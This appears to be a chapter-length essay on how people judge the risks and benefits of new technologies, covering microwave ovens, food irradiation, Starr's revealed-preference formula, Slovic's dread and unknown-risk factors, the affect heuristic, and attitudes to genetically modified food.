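In *Microwave Ovens*, the critic Paul Brodeur (1978) described how the government recalled some 36,000 General Electric ovens after finding that many exceeded the leakage limit, some by five or ten times. General Electric asked for an exemption but failed to convince officials that the leaks were harmless. Brodeur was right that the limit did not rest on long-term studies of people. He also listed two women who had worked with microwave ovens at the same school and both developed uterine cancer, but two cases cannot show a cause.

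### Why people bought the oven anyway

More than 800,000 Americans bought a microwave oven in 1975, and well over a million did in 1977. The table combines Liegey's estimate for 1971 with official figures from *Households With Selected Appliances and Types of Main Heating Fuel*, which covers 1978 to 2005, and *Appliances in U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA).

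| Year | US households with a microwave oven |
|---|---|
| 1971 | under 1% |
| 1980 | 14% |
| 1990 | 79% |
| 2001 | 86% |
| 2024 | 95% |

Microwave ownership rose fastest in the 1980s, from 34% of households in 1984 to 61% in 1987. In 2024, about half of American households used a microwave at least eight times a week.

The convenience of microwave ovens was less obvious to early owners than it seems now. In a 1973 *Consumer Reports* survey of 410 owners, only 28 said that the oven saved them time, and ten said that it took longer than an ordinary one. Advertisements had encouraged people to cook whole meals in it, but meat came out grey, so cooks had to brown it under the grill or hide it under a sauce. The oven was much better at reheating, and it became more useful as food companies adapted their products to it. According to ckbk's *Obstacles to Adoption*, foil wrappers blocked microwaves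 and damaged ovens, so oven manufacturers had to persuade food companies to change their packaging. Prices also fell. In the mid-1970s an average oven cost about $1,800 to $2,100 in 2020 money, and the buyers were mostly well-off. By 2000 the average countertop model in Liegey's sample cost $141.

Regulation had a clearer effect on leakage from microwave ovens than on public opinion. *Radiation Leakage of Before-Sale and Used Microwave Ovens*, from the Government of Canada, reports a marked fall in leakage after Canada introduced its rules. It also cites British surveys from 1980 to 1987 in which only a few ovens exceeded 5 milliwatts, and a German survey in which none exceeded 1 milliwatt. But the American limit cannot explain when ownership took off, because it was already in force when *Consumer Reports* refused to recommend any oven and had hardly changed when ownership took off a decade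 later. The limit may still have been necessary, because a run of proven injuries could have ruined the market.

Gamber cites a 1976 Consumers Union survey which suggested that people knew about the possible dangers of microwave ovens and bought them anyway. Fear did sometimes reduce sales. In July 1978, *Business Week* blamed a slump partly on Brodeur's book *The Zapping of America*. The slump did not last, although nobody had settled whether the ovens were safe. The FDA considers ovens that meet its standard safe, but acknowledges that scientists know less about low levels of exposure than about high ones.

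Owners' control over their ovens may help explain this. They could decide when to run the oven, step away from it, or get rid of it. They could also replace a bent door, have a service centre check for leaks, or buy a small $40 meter that Consumers Union found fairly sensitive. Brodeur objected that an ordinary person had no way of knowing how much an oven leaked, which was true of anyone without a meter. Owners could therefore choose whether to use the oven but only partly control the hazard. No survey from the period shows how much this control mattered to them. Falling prices and better uses fit the timing of the boom more closely, but control could explain why so many people were willing to take a risk that experts were still arguing about.

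### Approvals and labels for irradiated food

Governments approved irradiation one food at a time. Canada allowed it for potatoes in 1960, and the United States allowed it for wheat and flour in 1963 and for spices and poultry between 1985 and 1992. In 1993 an outbreak of *E. coli* from undercooked hamburgers killed four people and put hundreds in hospital, which strengthened the case for irradiating meat. The United States allowed it for fresh red meat from 2000, and for spinach and lettuce from 2008, two years after another *E. coli* outbreak. In 2002 Canadian officials proposed allowing irradiated beef, poultry, shrimp and mangoes, and they were still considering it in 2016.

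International bodies became more confident over the same period. In 1997 a joint study group of the World Health Organization and two other United Nations agencies concluded that irradiated food was safe at any dose that left it fit to eat.

Around 2010, American companies irradiated about 120,000 tons of food a year: 80,000 tons of spices, 20,000 of pet treats, 14,000 of fresh produce and 8,000 of ground beef. Asian companies irradiated about 285,000 tons in 2010, most of it in China, while companies in the European Union irradiated only about 9,300.

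These tonnages are weak evidence of what shoppers accept. In the United States, irradiated whole foods must carry a symbol and the words "treated with radiation" or "treated by irradiation", but a manufacturer that puts irradiated pepper in a sausage does not have to mention it. Spices made up 87% of the food that companies in the United States, Canada and Brazil irradiated in 2009, so most people who ate irradiated food there probably did not know it.

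Opponents associated irradiation with the nuclear industry and said that it created dangerous substances in food. Maherani and colleagues list four common fears: that the food causes cancer, that using the technology is risky, that radiation might escape from the plant, and that lorries would have to carry radioactive material. Only the first is about the food, so someone could believe that irradiated food was safe and still not want the plant nearby.

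The word "irradiation" was a problem for food sellers. In a 2002 survey by the American beef industry, 85% of participants said that they would accept irradiated beef if companies replaced the word, explained the process, offered untreated beef as well and improved the product. With so many conditions, the 85% should not be read as support for irradiated beef as it was then sold. Makers of microwave ovens had an easier time. They could call their product an "electronic oven" or a Radarange. The compulsory warning also gave owners something to do, such as checking the door, whereas a shopper worried by an irradiation label can only put the food back.

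### What happened when shops sold it

Irradiated food often did well in shops. In France in 1987, labelled irradiated strawberries sold well at 30% above the usual price, and only 2% of people rejected them. In Poland in 1987 and 1988, 90% of consumers accepted irradiated potatoes and 95% irradiated onions. In Argentina, shops sold six tons of irradiated onions and a ton of irradiated garlic in 1985 and 1986. In Thailand, more than 94% of consumers who tried an irradiated fermented sausage said they would buy it again.

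Some caution is needed with these trials. Maherani and colleagues, who collected the results, work at the Canadian Irradiation Centre and favour the technology. Most of the trials were short, and organisers had an incentive to choose good produce. Sales counts also leave out shoppers who saw the label and walked past. New Zealand provides better evidence because sales there continued for years. Imports of irradiated mangoes, lychees and papayas ranged from 256 to 1,205 tons between 2004 and 2010, and by 2016 New Zealanders were also buying irradiated tomatoes and peppers.

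People were less enthusiastic when researchers asked them about meat. After the American approval of 2000, only half of adults said they would buy irradiated ground beef or chicken, and only a quarter would pay more for it. Maherani and colleagues cite a study by Crowley and others which found that acceptance of irradiated meat depended on how much people feared irradiation, and that fear of bacteria made no clear difference. This would help explain why fruit sold better. Shoppers can see the benefit of irradiation in a fresh strawberry, but not in a hamburger that would otherwise have made them ill. Most people do not expect a hamburger to make them ill, so they put little value on the protection.

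Information helped, but many people remained unconvinced. In a Canadian study, 57% of participants had never heard of food irradiation, and 66% supported it after a short presentation. In Argentina, only 42% were willing to buy or eat irradiated spinach after reading about the process, and 35% remained doubtful. People who have just heard a favourable talk may also give the answer they think the speaker wants.

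Retailers are a further obstacle to irradiated food. Microwave ovens could spread one household at a time, and a manufacturer could make a profit from the few households that wanted one. Irradiated beef needs a processor to treat it and a supermarket to stock it. If half the customers say they would refuse it, the supermarket may never stock it, and the other half will be unable to buy it.

### Chosen and imposed radiation

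In early 1976 the US government admitted that the Soviet Union had been beaming microwaves at its embassy in Moscow. Newspapers reported cancer and blood disorders among the staff, and the State Department put aluminium screens over the windows. A State Department doctor later told the Senate that nobody had shown that the radiation caused any health problem. Some small-city newspapers printed Mother's Day advertisements for microwave ovens alongside the embassy story, and oven sales kept rising.

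Unlike the diplomats exposed to microwaves at the embassy, a family with a microwave oven had chosen it, benefited from it and could unplug it. Psychologists later measured voluntariness as one of the qualities that affect how risky a hazard seems. But the embassy exposure also differed in that it had gone on for years and came from a hostile government.

Microwaves in a food factory make a closer comparison, because the physics is the same as at home. Yet the shoppers whom Guzik and colleagues surveyed disliked microwave preservation, so people who use a microwave at home may still dislike food that a factory has treated with one. One possible reason is that the cook at home decides what to heat and saves the time herself, whereas in a factory the company decides and gains much of the benefit, such as a longer shelf life. People may also see reheating and preserving as different things.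 The ratings are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

People don't irradiate food at home, so shoppers can only control whether they buy it. A clear label and an untreated alternative beside it give them that control, which is one reason the French and New Zealand sales count as acceptance. Americans who eat irradiated spices in processed food haven't been asked to choose, so their consumption doesn't show acceptance in the same way.

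## How perceived risk and benefit came to be measured, 1969 to 2000

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, proposed a way to find out, without asking people, how much risk a society accepts. He compared the deaths caused by existing technologies with the benefits they brought, and treated the balance between the two as society's choice. By this reasoning, Americans who ate sausages containing irradiated pepper had accepted irradiation, whether or not they knew about it.

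Psychologists doubted that researchers could infer so much from accident records. Over the next three decades, they developed questionnaires that ask people how risky and how useful they find a technology. Researchers who study food and AI still use versions of these questionnaires.

### Starr's accident statistics

Economists call Starr's approach revealed preference, because it uses people's behaviour to infer what they want. He measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year. For a voluntary activity such as skiing, he measured the benefit as the amount the average participant spent on it. For an involuntary one such as the electricity supply, he estimated how much it added to people's incomes.

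Starr suggested that the risk people accept rises with roughly the third power of the benefit:

R = k·B³

R is the accepted risk, B is the benefit and k is a constant. If the benefit doubles, the accepted risk becomes 2³ = 8 times as high. He also suggested that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, which would make k about 1,000 times larger for skiing than for electricity. Finally, he thought that people judge other risks by comparing them with the risk of dying from disease.

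Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his cubic rule depended heavily on how he had handled the data. Part of his evidence came from mining, where accident rates seemed to rise with the third power of the hourly wage. But a mine would have to pay its workers something even if the job were safe. When Otway and Cohen subtracted $2.00 an hour for this basic pay, the rest of the wage rose roughly in proportion to the risk. Small coal mines also had more accidents than large ones but generally paid less, so danger was not the main influence on wages.

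Starr's comparison of different activities did not support a cubic rule either. For voluntary activities, the best-fitting exponent was 1.8, so doubling the benefit multiplied the accepted risk by about 3.5. For involuntary activities, the exponent was about 6, so the same doubling multiplied the accepted risk by about 64. The involuntary exponent rested on only three activities, because Otway and Cohen left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. The two fitted lines also crossed, so the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk was not fixed at 1,000 or any other number.

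The estimates of benefit were uncertain too. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year, assuming that national income would fall by almost a quarter without it. Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method, based on the industry's sales, gave about $100. If accepted risk rises with the cube of benefit, a tenfold change in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold change in accepted risk, so using the lower figure would be enough to move electricity from Starr's involuntary line to his voluntary one.

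Even perfect accident records would show only how many people died, not how dangerous people thought an activity was or what alternatives they had. Starr noted that Americans drove more as driving became safer. Otway and Cohen pointed out that disposable incomes grew about fourfold while car travel grew about sevenfold, so many people may have started driving simply because they could afford a car. Starr attached caveats to his results, but other writers often repeated his formulas without them.

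### The 1978 questionnaire

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, for which they asked people Starr's question directly. In Oregon, 76 members and members' husbands from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, smoking, food preservatives, vaccinations and bicycles. Having people rate many hazards on numerical scales became known as the psychometric paradigm.

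Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study almost unchanged. One group was told to judge only benefits and ignore the risks, while the other was told to judge only the risk of dying and ignore the benefits. Each person gave the least beneficial or least risky item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky got 20. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable at its present level, had to be made safer or could be riskier, and in the last two cases by how many times.

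The answers contradicted Starr's main assumption. Participants said the risk should be lower in half of the judgments and found the present level acceptable in only 40%. A society can evidently live with a risk for years even though many of its members think it is too high.

There was some support for Starr's idea that people accept more risk in return for more benefit. To estimate the acceptable risk of each item, the researchers divided its perceived risk by the number of times safer people wanted it to be. These acceptable levels rose with perceived benefit, but the correlation was only 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together perfectly, 0 means that they have no linear relation, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises.)

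### Dread risk and unknown risk

Participants also rated every item on nine seven-point scales. They considered, for example, whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether skill can protect them, and whether an accident kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Many of these ratings were correlated. In the later repeat of the study, for example, risks rated as poorly known to science also tended to be rated as poorly known to the people exposed to them, with a correlation of 0.85. Factor analysis replaces such correlated scales with a few broader ones. The researchers averaged everyone's ratings, which gave each of the 30 items nine average scores, one per scale. The first factor was the weighted combination of the nine scales that captured the most variation between items. The second was the combination that captured the most remaining variation without being correlated with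 the first.

The table gives the loadings from both studies. A loading is the correlation between a scale and a factor, so a loading near 1 or −1 means the two are almost interchangeable.

| A high rating means that the risk is | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
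| unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
| catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| likely to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In 1978 the first factor accounted for 59% of the variation and the second for 21%, so two numbers could replace nine with little loss of information. Researchers choose the names for the factors, and the 1978 team called them "technological risk" and "severity". The names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" became usual later. These later names fit the 2013 results better than the 1978 results, in which feelings of dread loaded about equally on both factors.

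Slovic made the two factors famous with a map of 81 hazards, published in *Science* in 1987. Dread risk increases from left to right and unknown risk from bottom to top. Nuclear reactor accidents are at the top right because people saw them as catastrophic and poorly understood. Handguns are at the bottom right because they are dreaded but well understood, and bicycles are at the bottom left.

Microwave ovens are at the top left of the map. People thought the hazard was new and hard to observe, but they did not expect an oven to kill many people at once. By the time the map appeared, most American households owned one. High unknown risk therefore did not stop people from buying a technology they felt little dread of. Slovic found that dread mattered more in general. The further to the right a hazard was, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to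 regulate it.

### Liking, risk and benefit

In many surveys, people rate riskier technologies as less useful than safer ones. One would expect the opposite, on average, among technologies still in use, because people tend to abandon dangerous things that bring little benefit, or governments ban them.

In 1994 Ali Alhakami and Slovic linked this pattern to people's feelings about each activity. Participants who liked an activity tended to rate its risk as low and its benefit as high, and those who disliked it did the opposite. Alhakami and Slovic suggested that people answered both questions from a single overall feeling, a shortcut later named the affect heuristic. But participants might also have reasoned carefully and given net answers, subtracting benefits from risks when asked about risk and risks from benefits when asked about benefit.

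In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues ran two experiments to separate the role of feeling from that of calculation in these judgments. In the first, 54 psychology students in Western Australia rated 23 items for risk and benefit on seven-point scales. About half had no time limit. The others had 5.2 seconds for each rating, with a clock on the screen and a beep if they were late. Hurrying people should weaken the inverse link between perceived risk and benefit if careful reasoning produced it, and strengthen it if a quick feeling did.

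The link did become stronger under time pressure. For each item, the researchers calculated whether students who saw more risk in it also saw less benefit. The average correlation was −0.12 without time pressure and −0.37 with it, and 19 of the 23 items had a more negative correlation under pressure. The correlation went from 0.07 to −0.71 for alcoholic drinks and from −0.01 to −0.35 for food irradiation, which suggests that students in a hurry judged irradiation largely by whether they liked the idea of it.

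Microwave ovens were one of the four exceptions, with a correlation of −0.23 without time pressure and −0.06 with it. Each group had fewer than thirty students, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The overall result was not very secure either. Finucane and colleagues calculated a correlation for each student across the items, and the average was −0.33 without time pressure and −0.45 with it, but the difference only approached statistical significance.

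The second experiment was a stronger test. At the University of Oregon, 219 students rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales. They then read a short text about each technology and rated that technology again. Depending on the group, the texts described the risk as high, the risk as low, the benefit as high or the benefit as low. Each text covered only risk or only benefit, so a student who judged the two separately had no reason to change the other rating.

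Many students also changed their rating of whichever one, risk or benefit, the text had left out. One text said that nuclear power had a good safety record and that federal inspectors were stationed at every plant. After reading it, students lowered their average rating of the risk from 7.48 to 6.61 and raised their average rating of the benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text did not mention benefits.

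The texts changed the rating they were meant to change in only half of the 657 cases. In 45% of those cases, the other rating moved as the affect heuristic predicts. It stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%.

These results complicate the trade-off model, which treats perceived benefit and perceived risk as separate contributions to a person's evaluation. Anna, the hypothetical shopper from the first section, had a benefit weight of 0.7 and a risk weight of 0.5. If the text about nuclear safety had lowered only her risk rating, by 0.87 points, her evaluation would have risen by 0.5 × 0.87 = 0.44. If her benefit rating had also risen by 0.77 points, as the students' average did, that would have added another 0.7 × 0.77 = 0.54, and more than half of the total gain from a text about safety would have come through perceived benefit.

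### The replication with 1,552 people

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with 776 Americans and 776 people in Britain, using the original texts. Most of the effect replicated. People who read that a technology was risky lowered their rating of its benefit by about 1.0 points on average, and those who read that it was safe raised it by about 0.7. People who read that a technology was useful lowered their rating of its risk by about 0.6.

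The exception was information that a technology had little benefit. It lowered perceived benefit but did not raise perceived risk, although the affect heuristic predicts that it should. Efendic and colleagues suggest that such information, for instance that natural gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigerators, may not stir much feeling. They also suggest that people may know that useless technologies are seldom very dangerous, and that this may offset the predicted rise in perceived risk.

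Neither the original experiment nor the replication measured whether the texts changed people's feelings about each technology. Readers could instead have reasoned, for example, that an industry careful enough to be safe is probably competent in other ways. We can be fairly confident that information about risk changes perceived benefit, but less confident that it does so by changing people's feelings.

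### Averages and individuals

The map and most of the correlations behind it use average ratings, which follow much clearer patterns than individual ratings do. Suppose each person's rating is a shared opinion plus a personal quirk. If the quirks are independent, averaging the ratings of 100 people shrinks the quirks' typical size to a tenth, leaving mostly the shared opinion. Correlations between averages can therefore be very high even if quirks make up most of each person's rating.

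In the first experiment by Finucane and colleagues, for example, the correlation between the average risk and average benefit ratings of 21 items was −0.62 among students who had unlimited time. When calculated separately for each student, the correlation averaged only −0.33. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that the two ratings have in common, which is 38% for the averages and about 11% for a student with a typical correlation. Individual students' correlations ranged from −0.73 to +0.30, so some students tended to rate riskier items as more beneficial.

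One of the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg's main criticisms of the psychometric paradigm was that its scales explained most of the variation between average ratings of hazards but only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. He also thought the original nine scales left out an important factor, whether people believe that a technology interferes with nature.

The map is still useful despite his criticism, because a government that wants to know which of two technologies will worry the public more needs averages. But the map does not show which customers will refuse a company's product, or why neighbours with similar lives disagree about it.

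### What had changed by 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the 1978 study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The participants ranked the 30 items in much the same order as the League members had, with correlations of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were still near the top for risk. Two factors still accounted for most of the variation in the nine scales.

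The factors had changed somewhat, as the table above shows. Lack of control, which had belonged mainly to unknown risk, now belonged mainly to dread, and involuntariness was split evenly between the two factors. Dread also accounted for more of the variation, 37% instead of 21%.

Nuclear power moved the most. In 1978 it was extreme on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of the 30 items for unknown risk. Although it had become more familiar, people still gave it the highest dread rating of any item and the second-highest risk score. Vaccinations scored higher on both factors than in 1978, even though scientists had learned more about them since. Neither change fits the idea that people come to trust a technology as it becomes familiar.

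In 2013, items that scored higher on unknown risk got lower scores for perceived risk. Food colouring and food preservatives are the clearest case. Participants thought their risks were the least well known of all 30 items, both to science and to the people exposed, yet gave both the lowest risk score, tied with contraceptives. The question's wording probably explains much of this, because participants were rating the risk of dying, and handguns and smoking are old, well-understood causes of death. Shoppers in Guzik's survey rated preservatives poorly when asked about their general attitude, so a low score for risk of death does not mean that people like a product.

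The results on acceptability replicated less well than the map did. In 1978, people had wanted the largest safety improvements for the items they thought riskiest, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Participants gave handguns the highest risk score, but on average they thought the present level of risk from handguns was about right. Acceptable risk no longer rose with perceived benefit either.

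There was also no overall relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, in 2013 or in 1978. This conflicts with the affect heuristic, which implies that a shared dislike of a technology should raise its average perceived risk and lower its average perceived benefit. How strongly the two seem to be linked may depend partly on how researchers ask about them. Participants in both studies judged either risk or benefit and were firmly told to ignore the other, whereas the students in the affect experiments rated both and could use "risky" to mean "bad".

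Both samples were small, and liberal members of an Oregon civic group are not directly comparable with online workers from across the country. Fox-Glassman and Weber therefore treat the shifts on the map as rough estimates and cannot say what caused them.

### Public values or public errors

Slovic and his colleagues also gave the list of 30 items to specialists in risk assessment. In results published in 1979, the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest item and the specialists ranked it twentieth. The specialists' ratings matched the number of deaths each item caused in a year much more closely than the League members' ratings did. Yet the League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list. They were worried about an exceptional year in which a reactor accident might kill thousands.

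Slovic took this as evidence that the public and the specialists meant different things by "risk". He argued in 1987 that ordinary people may lack information, but that their idea of risk goes beyond the number of deaths to include legitimate concerns that specialists leave out. Someone can know exactly how many people mountaineering and nuclear power kill and still think the deaths from nuclear power matter more, because mountaineers choose to climb, while people living near a reactor may have had no say in it. On this view, a government that considers only death tolls is ignoring its citizens' values.

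Other scholars saw more error than value in public judgments. In *Risk Within Reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) argued that people struggle to understand very small probabilities, such as the difference between a risk of one in ten million and one in 100,000. In a population of 100 million, the first would kill 10 people and the second 1,000. If people find both risks equally frightening, a government that responds to public fear may spend as much on preventing the 10 deaths as the 1,000. Linnerooth-Bayer, in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, examines their broader claim that officials overreact to unlikely but vivid dangers such as nuclear accidents and do too little about voluntary risks.

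In 1999 Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how such errors could spread through a society. They started from the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. A dramatic report makes a danger easy to recall. People who know little about it then take their neighbours' alarm as evidence, and become alarmed themselves, which persuades others in turn. People with doubts may keep quiet to avoid seeming callous. The media and politicians respond to the growing concern, which makes the danger still easier to recall. Kuran and Sunstein called this an availability cascade and noted that campaigners and companies can start one deliberately.

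One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases was Alar, a chemical that American growers used on apples. In 1989 a television programme reported that it could cause cancer in children. Apple sales fell sharply, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from food use within months. Kuran and Sunstein thought the reaction far out of proportion to the evidence. Government scientists did regard a breakdown product of Alar as a probable cause of cancer, but they estimated a much smaller risk than the campaigners did. Kuran and Sunstein wanted regulators to rely more on scientific review and cost-benefit comparisons, to protect policy from such surges of public alarm.

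Specialists and the public are partly talking about different things. Specialists have no special authority on whether a thousand deaths in one accident are worse than a thousand separate deaths, because that is a question of values. How often reactors fail is a question of fact, and a frightened public can get it wrong. The League members' view of nuclear power combined a strong aversion to disasters with an estimate of how bad a disastrous year would be. A single rating of "risk" cannot show how much each contributed, and distrust of the people who run the plants may have added to both.

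The affect experiments make it harder to treat every public rating as a considered value. If a paragraph about safety inspectors can make nuclear power seem more useful, some of the benefit people report reflects how they feel about the technology. Slovic, who helped run those experiments, did not conclude that feelings are mere mistakes. A feeling can also sum up years of experience that a person could not easily put into words.

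The ranking of risks hardly changed in the 35 years to 2013, which is some evidence against the idea that most public fears come from cascades of passing alarm. But the list consists mainly of long-established activities, and surveys 35 years apart could miss a scare like the one over Alar, which may be over in a few months. Of the items on the list, vaccinations best fit Kuran and Sunstein's account, since they came to seem more dreaded and less well understood while the scientific evidence for their safety grew.

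## Genetically modified food and the limits of familiarity, 1996 to 2020

Genetically modified (GM) food comes from plants or animals whose genes scientists have altered directly, for instance by inserting a gene that protects a crop from insects. People in Europe turned against it. Many of its supporters had expected people to stop worrying once they had learned what it was and eaten it for years without harm, as had happened with pasteurised milk. Psychologists already had questionnaires for measuring perceived risk and benefit, so they could study the rejection as it happened.

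### Rejection in Europe and unease in America

American farmers took up GM crops in the mid-1990s. According to *Signaling impacts of GMO labeling on fruit and vegetable demand*, the crops mainly benefited growers, because they were more resistant to pests and diseases. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began to sell purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled and cheaper than ordinary purée, and at first it sold well. By the end of 1999 both chains had withdrawn it, after newspapers and environmental groups campaigned against GM food. The European Union approved no new GM crops between late 1998 and 2004. Scott et al. (2016) write in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* that eight European countries later used a "safeguard clause" to stop farmers growing particular crops.

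Scientists had not found new dangers in the meantime. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) declared in 2012 that every respected organisation that had examined the evidence had found GM food no riskier to eat than other food. Yet in a 2015 survey by the Pew Research Center, only 37% of American adults thought GM food was safe to eat, compared with 88% of AAAS members. The two groups differed more on this than on any other issue in the survey, including climate change and evolution.

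Americans had by then been eating GM maize and soya in packaged food for almost twenty years, but many probably did not know it, just as people eat irradiated pepper in sausages without knowing. American consumption is therefore a poor test of whether familiarity increases acceptance, since people can hardly get used to something they don't know they are eating.

Ignorance was an obvious explanation for the distrust. In a 2013 survey, 54% of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about biotechnology. On an earlier quiz of four true-or-false questions, Americans averaged 60.8%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Scholars use the term "deficit model" for the belief that people distrust science because they know too little about it. If this model were right, public opinion should have moved closer to scientists' views as people learned more and time passed.

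Some of the opposition did not depend on getting facts wrong. A cautious person could accept all the safety studies and still think twenty years was too short to rule out slow effects on health or wildlife. Others disliked the technology for being unnatural. More years of safe use would not answer that objection, and the technology might still seem unnatural once it was no longer new. Europeans and Americans already prized naturalness before GM food appeared, according to an academic overview summarised in Neuroscience News' *Confronting 'Yucky' Attitudes About Genetically Engineered Foods*. *How Technology Features Influence Public Response to New Agrifood Technologies* (2016) found that perceived newness and perceived naturalness both affected how people responded to food technologies.

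### Perceived risk and perceived benefit both rose

Frewer, van der Lans and colleagues (2013), in *Public Perceptions of Agri-food Applications of Genetic Modification*, pooled the results of 70 articles to compare attitudes across regions, years and uses. They found that perceived risk and perceived benefit had both increased over time. The rise in perceived risk counts against the idea that time alone reassures people. But public opinion did not simply become more negative, since people also came to see more benefit in the technology.

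In the trade-off model, the effect of such a change depends on a person's weights. Suppose both ratings rise by one point for Anna and Ben, the hypothetical shoppers from the first section. Anna's evaluation rises by 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, while Ben's falls by 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5. They now disagree more, even though they have learned the same things about GM food.

The trend is less reliable than one from a single repeated survey, because the 70 articles covered different people and used different questions. Frewer and colleagues also found that people accepted GM plants more readily than GM animals, and that Europeans saw more risk and less benefit than North Americans and Asians did. The contrast between regions may depend on what researchers measure. Another meta-analysis from 2013, by Hess and others, did not confirm a general aversion to food biotechnology among European consumers, according to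 a summary by Agri-Réseau (2013), an agricultural information service in Quebec.

Benefits to consumers seem to matter a good deal. A meta-analysis in a thesis by Pakseresht (2017) found that consumers considered GM food inferior to ordinary food when it benefited farming, but liked it better when they benefited themselves. Rowe and Watermeyer, in a review for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, expected GM foods with health or environmental benefits to be more acceptable than the early ones, which had mostly helped producers. They also noted that people view biotechnology more favourably in medicine than in food, because the medical benefits are clearer. For similar reasons, Bearth, Kaptan and Kessler (2022), in *Genome-edited versus genetically-modified tomatoes*, advise communicators to discuss tangible benefits and trade-offs as well as safety.

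Even a large benefit may not be enough to win public acceptance. Scientists developed "golden rice" to provide poor farming families in Africa and Asia with beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A can blind children, but opponents still strongly resisted the rice.

Bearth and Siegrist's pooled studies varied too much to settle whether perceived risk or perceived benefit matters more. They also examined the correlation between the two perceptions, using a random-effects meta-analysis, which allows the true correlation to differ between studies instead of treating every difference as chance. This correlation also varied widely, so people's tendency to see foods they consider risky as less useful, which the affect heuristic would explain, is much stronger in some studies than in others.

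### Trust as a cause or a symptom

Few shoppers can check whether a GM crop is safe, so they have to rely on the companies that sell it and the scientists who test it. In 2000 the Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist built this into a model of how people come to accept gene technology. In his model, trust does not affect acceptance directly. People who trust the institutions see more benefit and less risk, and these two perceptions then determine acceptance. In a simplified form:

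B = b₀ + p·T

R = r₀ − q·T

T is trust, B is perceived benefit and R is perceived risk. The constants b₀ and r₀ are the benefit and risk that a person with no trust would perceive. One more point of trust raises perceived benefit by p and lowers perceived risk by q. When we put both equations into the trade-off model, V = a + b·B − c·R, an extra point of trust raises the evaluation V by b·p + c·q.

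If p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, for example, Anna's evaluation rises by 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.58. Ben's rises by 0.7 × 0.4 + 1.2 × 0.6 = 1.00, because he gives risk more weight. If the model is right, a company might win over a worried customer like Ben by becoming more trustworthy, without changing its product.

A rival explanation is that people start with a general attitude to GM food and express it in all their answers to researchers' questions. Those who dislike the technology call it risky and useless, and say they distrust the people behind it. The three ratings would then be correlated as Siegrist's model predicts, but a campaign that raised trust might not raise acceptance.

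Siegrist's own later work gives the rival reading some support. In two experiments reported in *Biased perception about gene technology*, Siegrist, Hartmann and Sütterlin (2016) described a new maize variety that increased a farmer's yield and income. They told some participants it was traditionally bred and others it was genetically modified. Participants thought the same gain mattered less to the farmer when the maize was GM. Their opinion of the technology must therefore have affected how they judged its benefit.

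Surveys alone cannot easily distinguish between the two accounts. Scott et al. adapted Siegrist's scales for a 2013 survey of Americans and used them to predict support for laws restricting GM food. Perceived risk was a strong predictor, with a standardised weight of 0.55. Trust added nothing once they controlled for perceived risk and benefit, which fits Siegrist's claim that trust works only through those perceptions. But it also fits the idea of a single general attitude, because if risk ratings already capture that attitude, trust has little to add. Perceived benefit added nothing either, which the simple trade-off model does not predict. People may weigh benefit when they choose food for themselves but think mostly about harm when they consider what the law should allow.

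### A questionnaire for distrust of food technology

Some people seem to distrust new food processes of every kind. Cox and Evans developed the Food Technology Neophobia Scale to identify them (*Construction and validation of a psychometric scale to measure consumers' fears*, 2008). An older questionnaire measured reluctance to try unfamiliar foods, such as foreign dishes, but it was less suitable for familiar foods made in new ways. Cox and Evans started with 81 statements, cut them to 31 after testing them on 193 people, and then to 13 after testing those 31 on another 459.

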